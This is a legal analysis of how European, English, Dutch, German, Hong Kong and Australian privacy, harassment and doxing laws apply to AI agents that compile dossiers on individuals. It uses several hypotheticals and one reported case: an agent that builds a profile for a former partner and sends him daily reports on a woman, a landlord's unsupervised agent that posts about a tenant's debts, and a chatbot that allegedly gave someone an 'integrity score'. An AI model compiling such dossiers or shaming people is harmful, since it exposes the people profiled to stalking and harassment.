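In the European Union, a company generally needs a legal justification for compiling a dossier, even if every fact in it is already public. In England and Wales, someone can be guilty of harassment without realising that his conduct amounts to it, if he should have realised. In the Netherlands, obtaining a person's details in order to frighten her is itself a crime. These rules cover more of an AI agent's work than American law does. But EU data protection law may not apply to a former partner who keeps the dossier to himself, and regulators struggle to enforce it against companies abroad.

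### Public facts are still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, with no general exception for public facts. It regulates collecting, consulting, combining and disclosing this information, so it covers searching for facts about someone, compiling them and handing them over. A regulator can enforce it without showing that anyone meant harm.

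Two cases under an earlier EU directive with much the same definitions show how this applies to dossiers. In *Satamedia* (2008), a Finnish company copied the tax details of 1.2 million people from public files and printed them in a newspaper, and a related firm offered them by text message. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law covered this even though the information had already been published, because a general exception for published data would largely defeat the law's purpose.

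*Google Spain* (2014) is even closer to an agent's work. Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop showing links, in searches for his name, to two 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. Google argued that it didn't know which of the pages it indexed contained personal data, and that the websites were responsible. The court disagreed, saying that a search for someone's name produces "a more or less detailed profile" from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. Google had to remove links when the person's rights outweighed the public's interest, although the newspaper could leave the notices online.

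The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about rap sheets, but it was deciding only what a federal agency had to release, whereas the European court imposed duties on a private company. If a list of links counts as a profile, a dossier that an agent has written from the same pages clearly does too.

### Legitimate interests

A company that compiles a dossier needs one of six legal bases. The subject will rarely consent, so the company would usually rely on "legitimate interests". The company or a third party must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the subject's interests must not outweigh it.

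The landlord has a legitimate interest in whether the woman pays her rent. That might justify checking for unpaid court judgments, but it is hard to see why he needs to know which evenings her running club meets. In a 2017 Latvian case, a tram and trolleybus company wanted the details of a taxi passenger whose door had scraped one of its vehicles. The Court of Justice accepted that suing somebody for damage is a legitimate reason to find out who they are. A creditor or process server could make the same argument, but a man who wants to terrify his former partner has no legitimate interest.

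The company running the agent has a harder task, because it must justify the processing without knowing which of these people is asking. It could argue that most users have good reasons, but the test also requires the processing to be necessary, and an agent told to "find out everything about this person" will probably collect more than is necessary.

The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Companies usually need explicit consent or another specific exception to process it. One exception covers facts that a person has "manifestly made public", but the Court of Justice reads it narrowly. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024 the court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about it gathered elsewhere. The court has also applied the stricter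 rules to information that reveals such facts only indirectly. The operator of an agent that infers the woman's religion from photographs of her at a church would therefore need a specific exception, not just a legitimate interest.

### Telling the subject

A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the subject must normally notify the subject within a month. If it plans to give the data to somebody else, it must notify the subject by the time it first does so. Read literally, this requires an agent's operator to notify the woman by the time it gives the user the dossier about her.

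The duty to notify people has exceptions, including when contacting them would take disproportionate effort. Bisnode, a business information company, relied on that exception in Poland after it took millions of people's details from public registers. It emailed those whose addresses it had and posted a notice on its website for the rest. In 2019 the Polish regulator fined it about €220,000. Of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode did inform, more than 12,000 objected, which suggests that notice matters. The exception would be hard to justify for an AI agent that has just found a person's email address, because emailing that person would take little effort.

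The woman can also ask a company what data it holds about her and where the data came from. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people are generally entitled to know who received their data, not just the kinds of recipient. She might therefore learn that her former partner had requested a dossier on her. But he could use the same right to find out that she had requested one on him. The company could refuse him on the grounds that the right isn't absolute and her safety matters more, but only if it knew she was in danger.

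If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object. It must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling reasons that override hers or needs the data for a legal claim. She can often have the data erased. As with Daniel's Law notices, though, the company would also have to check later searches against her request.

### Reporters

The GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect freedom of expression. Without an exemption, a reporter investigating where a councillor lived might have to warn her. A person doesn't have to work for a newspaper to qualify. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice said that a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian station and put the video on YouTube might qualify if his purpose was to inform the public.

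Publishing data in bulk may not count as journalism. After the *Satamedia* case returned to Finland, the country's highest administrative court decided that printing the whole tax database wasn't journalism. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled by 15 votes to two that the resulting ban didn't violate freedom of expression. It accepted that the public had an interest in being able to consult tax records, but not necessarily in receiving raw data on over a million people without any analysis. A reporter who uses a dossier to establish one fact therefore has a much stronger legal position than one who posts all of it.

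### Does the GDPR cover a private user?

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". A man doesn't need a legal basis to keep his relatives' birthdays on his phone, and the former partner would say that a dossier on his own laptop is just as private.

He would lose that protection if he published it. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made a web page about 18 of her colleagues. It gave some of their telephone numbers and mentioned that one had injured her foot. She meant no harm, and some of the page was supposed to be funny. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that publishing the page was not a household activity, because an unlimited number of people could read it.

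*Ryneš* (2014) makes it less certain that someone who compiles a dossier is safe if he publishes nothing. After repeated attacks on his family's home, František Ryneš installed a camera that recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The footage helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the filming. The EU Court of Justice held that the exemption for personal or household activity didn't apply, because the camera pointed outwards from his home at a public space. It added that protecting his family and property could still be a legitimate interest.

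Like the camera in *Ryneš*, an agent that reports every morning on where the woman has been monitors what happens outside the man's home, and it follows one person instead of watching a footpath. That is a good argument for applying the GDPR to him. But people look each other up all the time, and the regulation's preamble lists social networking and other online activity as possible household uses. If *Ryneš* covered every search for a name, a woman checking her date's background would need a legal basis and might have to notify him. A court could reasonably distinguish a single search from months of monitoring, but the Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on this.

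The company running the agent can't rely on the exemption because, under the preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. The company's duties are less clear. A "controller", which decides why and how to process data, has nearly all the duties described above. A "processor", which acts on a controller's instructions, has far fewer. The company would prefer to be a processor, with the user as controller. But it decides where the agent searches, what it refuses and how long the results are kept, and *Google Spain* held that a company making similar decisions was a controller. If the company were only a processor, an exempt user could obtain a dossier for which nobody needed a legal basis.

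Australia's privacy law has a similar gap because it exempts what individuals do in their personal or domestic affairs. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Doxxing and Privacy Reforms* (2024) pointed out this exemption when the government was considering a new law against doxing.

### Regulators and courts since 2025

European authorities have dealt more often with collecting public data to train AI than with agents that profile one person. In May 2025, a German appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public posts, partly because Meta said it would leave out identifiers such as names and postal addresses. The next month, the French regulator CNIL said that legitimate interests can justify scraping, the automated copying of web pages, to develop AI. It expected developers to limit what they collect and to respect sites that refuse scraping. These decisions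 give little support to a company whose agent starts with a name and searches for an address.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the ICO, published a report on agents on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026). The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly, let it process more personal information than the task needs, or let it infer sensitive facts by accident. All three could easily happen when a user asks for everything about a person. The ICO also lists the division of duties between controllers and processors as an unsettled risk. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report isn't formal guidance, so a company can't treat it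 as a list of what is allowed.

The most important recent ruling, *Russmedia* (December 2025), concerns content that users post. A user of a Romanian website had posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but others had already copied it. The Court of Justice held that the site's operator was a controller. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, the operator had to check whether the advertiser was the person described and, if not, whether that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. The operator couldn't avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that protect hosting services.

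American courts took nearly the opposite approach in *Zeran* and *Herrick*, protecting services that had ignored victims' complaints. A company whose agent finds and writes the information itself would have even less reason to expect protection in Europe.

### Harassment in England and Wales

The UK's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows or "ought to know" that it does. They ought to know if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think it was harassment. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress, and a course of conduct against one person must involve conduct on at least two occasions. Harassment is a crime under the Act, and the victim can also sue.

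Courts apply the standard strictly. In *R v Colohan* (2001), a man with schizophrenia had sent abusive and threatening letters to his member of parliament. He argued that the jury should consider what a reasonable person with his illness would have realised. The Court of Appeal rejected this, partly because many of the people the Act was meant to stop are obsessive or unwell.

In 2012 Parliament added a separate stalking offence, with a list of typical behaviour that includes following a person, contacting her, publishing material about her, watching or spying on her, and monitoring her use of the internet or email. An agent that reports each day on the woman's posts does something very similar to monitoring her internet use, although Parliament may have meant the interception of private messages. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison. A more serious offence carries up to ten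 years, and requires that the victim fear violence or suffer serious alarm or distress that substantially affects her daily life.

The former partner could therefore be guilty even if he thought his daily reports were harmless. He still has some protection if the woman never learns of them. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge, described harassment as conduct that is "calculated to and does cause" alarm, fear or distress, and reports she doesn't know about have caused her none. If she finds out, prosecutors don't have to prove that he wanted to upset her.

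### When a machine does the harassing

English courts have already considered a harassment claim over computer-generated letters. After Lisa Ferguson left British Gas for another energy supplier, the company kept sending her bills for money she didn't owe and threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. The letters continued despite her repeated complaints. When she sued for harassment, the company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them.

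In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), England's Court of Appeal let Lisa Ferguson's harassment claim over the company's bills and letters go ahead. British Gas argued that the letters were computer-generated, but Lord Justice Jacob pointed out that real people program computers and enter the data. The company also objected that she had not identified an employee who knew what was happening. This didn't persuade the judges, since the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also covers what a defendant ought to know. The ruling was preliminary and didn't establish that British Gas had harassed her.

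The landlord whose agent shamed his tenant would be in more trouble in England than under most American laws. If the agent posted about her debts every week instead of once, an English court would ask whether a reasonable person would have seen the posts as harassment, even if the landlord truthfully said he only wanted his rent.

The landlord might do better by arguing that he hadn't read the posts, since the reasonable person has "the same information" as the defendant. The agent's log contained everything, but it isn't clear that a court would count the log as information in his possession. If it didn't, he could benefit from never reading the log. A judge might reply that he knew he had given an unsupervised agent a social media account and told it to recover a debt, and that this was enough information. Ferguson's case doesn't settle the question, because British Gas had received her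 complaints.

An objective standard is also less useful against the company that supplied the agent. British Gas sent the letters to its former customer itself, but an AI company that answers one man's questions hasn't obviously pursued a course of conduct against the woman, regardless of what it ought to have known.

### Purpose as a defence

Purpose matters in English law mainly as a defence. The Act excuses conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, and conduct pursued to prevent or detect crime. The reasonableness defence should protect most reporters. In *Thomas v News Group Newspapers* (2001), the Court of Appeal said that press articles would amount to harassment only in exceptional circumstances, but it allowed a claim by a police station clerk who had received hate mail after *The Sun* published her name, race and workplace.

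The second defence was the issue in *Hayes v Willoughby*. Timothy Willoughby had fallen out with his former employer, Michael Hayes, and spent years accusing him of fraud and tax evasion in letters to the police and other authorities. Investigators found nothing, but Willoughby carried on. The defence as written doesn't say the purpose has to be reasonable, and Willoughby sincerely believed in what he was doing.

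The UK Supreme Court ruled against Willoughby by four votes to one. The majority held that a purpose of detecting crime must at least be rational, so a person who claims that purpose must have thought about the evidence and concluded that his conduct was an appropriate response. By the end, Willoughby's campaign no longer had any logical connection with the evidence.

AI agents make this test more important because they can keep supplying an obsessive user with new coincidences that look suspicious. A man who keeps pursuing a woman because software gave her an integrity score of 26%, as a chatbot allegedly did in the *Doe* case, would have trouble showing that he had thought rationally about the evidence. An operator who relied on the agent to assess the evidence would have the same trouble. A survivor who watches for signs that her abuser is about to break a court order has a much better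 claim to the defence.

### Doxing crimes in four places

Several governments have created specific crimes for doxing. Like the American statutes, most of them target disclosure, but they differ on the mental state.

| Place | Act | Mental state | Maximum prison term | Could it cover a dossier that the user never shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, article 285d | Obtaining, distributing or otherwise making available personal data | Purpose of frightening someone, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work | 2 years, or a third more if the victim is, for example, a politician or journalist acting in that role | Yes |
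| Germany, section 126a | Disseminating personal data publicly, at a meeting or to a group too large to control | Intent to expose someone to the danger of a serious crime or certain other offences | 2 years, or 3 if the data are not generally accessible | No |
| Hong Kong, section 64 | Disclosing personal data without consent | Intent to cause specified harm, or recklessness about it | 2 years, or 5 if harm results | No |
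| Australia, sections 474.17C and 474.17D | Making personal data available, publishing or distributing them by phone or internet | Intent to distribute, and recklessness about whether reasonable people would find the way of doing it menacing or harassing | 6 years, or 7 for targeting a group because of, for example, race or religion | No |

The Dutch crime fits AI agents best. *Wet van 12 juli 2023 tot wijziging van het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (Staatsblad, 2023), the act that created it, covers anyone who obtains another person's data in order to frighten that person. The former partner could commit the crime as soon as the agent answers him, before he publishes anything or goes near the woman's home. At that point, he would probably not yet have done enough to violate the federal American statute. Dutch prosecutors would still have to prove his purpose, which is as hard as in the United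 States. The act also covers using a third person's data to frighten somebody, so it might cover a man who posts the woman's old address, where another family now lives. The Texas law appears to miss that case.

German doxing law normally doesn't cover compiling a list and passing it around a purely private circle, according to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag (2021), Germany's parliament. Posting one person's details on an open website is enough for an offence, and sending them to a large closed chat group may be too. Legislators were responding to "enemy lists" of political opponents, of which the federal police had counted 27 by July 2021. They considered covering only information that wasn't generally accessible, but critics objected that public details can endanger people too. The English text of the criminal code published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, shows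 the resulting compromise, in which the offence covers both kinds of information but carries a longer maximum sentence for data that are not generally accessible.

Hong Kong's law is the easiest to apply to someone who was careless about the danger. The territory's privacy regulator explains that recklessness is enough and that harm to the subject's family also counts (PCPD, 2026). The "specified harm" includes pestering, psychological harm and harm that makes people worry about their safety, according to Boase Cohen & Collins' *Anti-doxxing law begins to bite*. Prosecutors used to have to show that the data came from an organisation that hadn't agreed to release them. BCLP's *Hong Kong PDPO amended to criminalise doxxing* says the source no longer matters, so facts copied from public websites qualify.

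The wording of the Hong Kong offence doesn't require a disclosure to be public, either. On a literal reading, an agent's private answer to one user could be a disclosure, and the company's liability would depend on whether somebody there had recognised the risk and ignored it. A complaint like the one Doe sent to OpenAI would be damaging evidence against the company.

Australia seems to have gone furthest, because its offence depends on what "reasonable persons" would regard as menacing or harassing. The text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) doesn't mention what the offender intended, so the default rules in Australia's criminal code apply. Prosecutors must show that the person meant to distribute the information and was at least reckless about whether the way he did it was menacing or harassing. The standard is therefore less objective than the English one. Somebody who never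 realised how his post would look could be guilty of harassment in England but not of doxing in Australia.

Australia's definition of personal data is unusually broad. Its examples include names, photographs, workplaces and places of worship. The running club's timetable isn't among them, but information that helps people locate the woman would also count.

### The cost to reporting

Critics say laws this broad can be used against the press. In 2018, Romanian journalists at RISE Project published documents about a powerful politician's links to a company under investigation for fraud. Romania's data protection authority demanded to know where they got the information and mentioned fines of up to €20 million. The GDPR's defenders can fairly answer that it requires an exemption for journalism and that Romania wrote a narrow one. But each country writes its own exemption, so the requirement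 didn't help the journalists much.

Doxing crimes raise the same concern. Security Management's *Doxing delen van persoonsgegevens met als doel intimidatie wordt strafbaar* describes an early draft of the Dutch law that protected people who believed in good faith that publication was in the public interest. The enacted text has no such exception, so a reporter must rely on not having meant to intimidate anyone, which should normally be enough. The act also increases the sentence when the victim is a journalist gathering news.

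The law is less certain for reporters in Australia. Griffiths and McGovern (2024) recount in *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* that the government began consulting on a doxing law after pro-Palestinian activists published the details of almost 600 Jewish writers, artists and academics from a WhatsApp group. They also report that one senator wanted the offence amended because it might be too wide, and that the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey urged care to protect political communication. Mondaq's *Criminal Offences Relating to Doxxing in Australia are Broader than Required* criticises the law for having no exemption for journalists or whistleblowers.

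According to Moray & Agnew's *Doxxing privacy laws with criminal implications*, reporting and political debate aren't typically menacing or harassing. That is true of a story about whether a councillor lives in her district. It is less reassuring for a reporter who names members of an extremist group, because some readers will see that as harassment and others as a public service. Germany handles this case better because its offence excludes reporting on current events. The Bundestag's researchers say the exclusion also protects associations that publish research to expose extremists.

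### Enforcement across borders

The other common criticism is that European rules look strict but foreign companies can ignore them. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of photographs from public websites and built a search engine that identifies people by their faces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total since 2022. Clearview has no office in the EU, maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and appears to have paid little or nothing.

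Clearview is losing the legal argument, at least. The GDPR can apply to a company abroad if it monitors how people in the EU behave, and the UK version has a similar rule. A British tribunal overturned the ICO's £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back. It held that monitoring can include automatically collecting data that a client may use later, even if no one is actively watching. A foreign firm that sells dossiers on British residents could expect the same ruling, though that wouldn't guarantee that the ICO could collect a fine.

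Regulators have other ways to pressure foreign firms. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Hong Kong's regulator can order the removal of doxing material posted anywhere if the subject lives in Hong Kong or was there at the time, according to CLIC's *Cessation notice*. The large AI laboratories are easier to reach than Clearview because they have European offices and paying customers. A GDPR fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which is hard to ignore for a company that wants to stay in the EU market.

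None of this does much to stop a man who runs a downloaded model at home. No company receives his requests, he may fall within the household exemption, and no regulator is likely to hear of him. If he lives in the Netherlands and means to frighten the woman, he has already committed a crime, but the police can't act unless they find out about the dossier.
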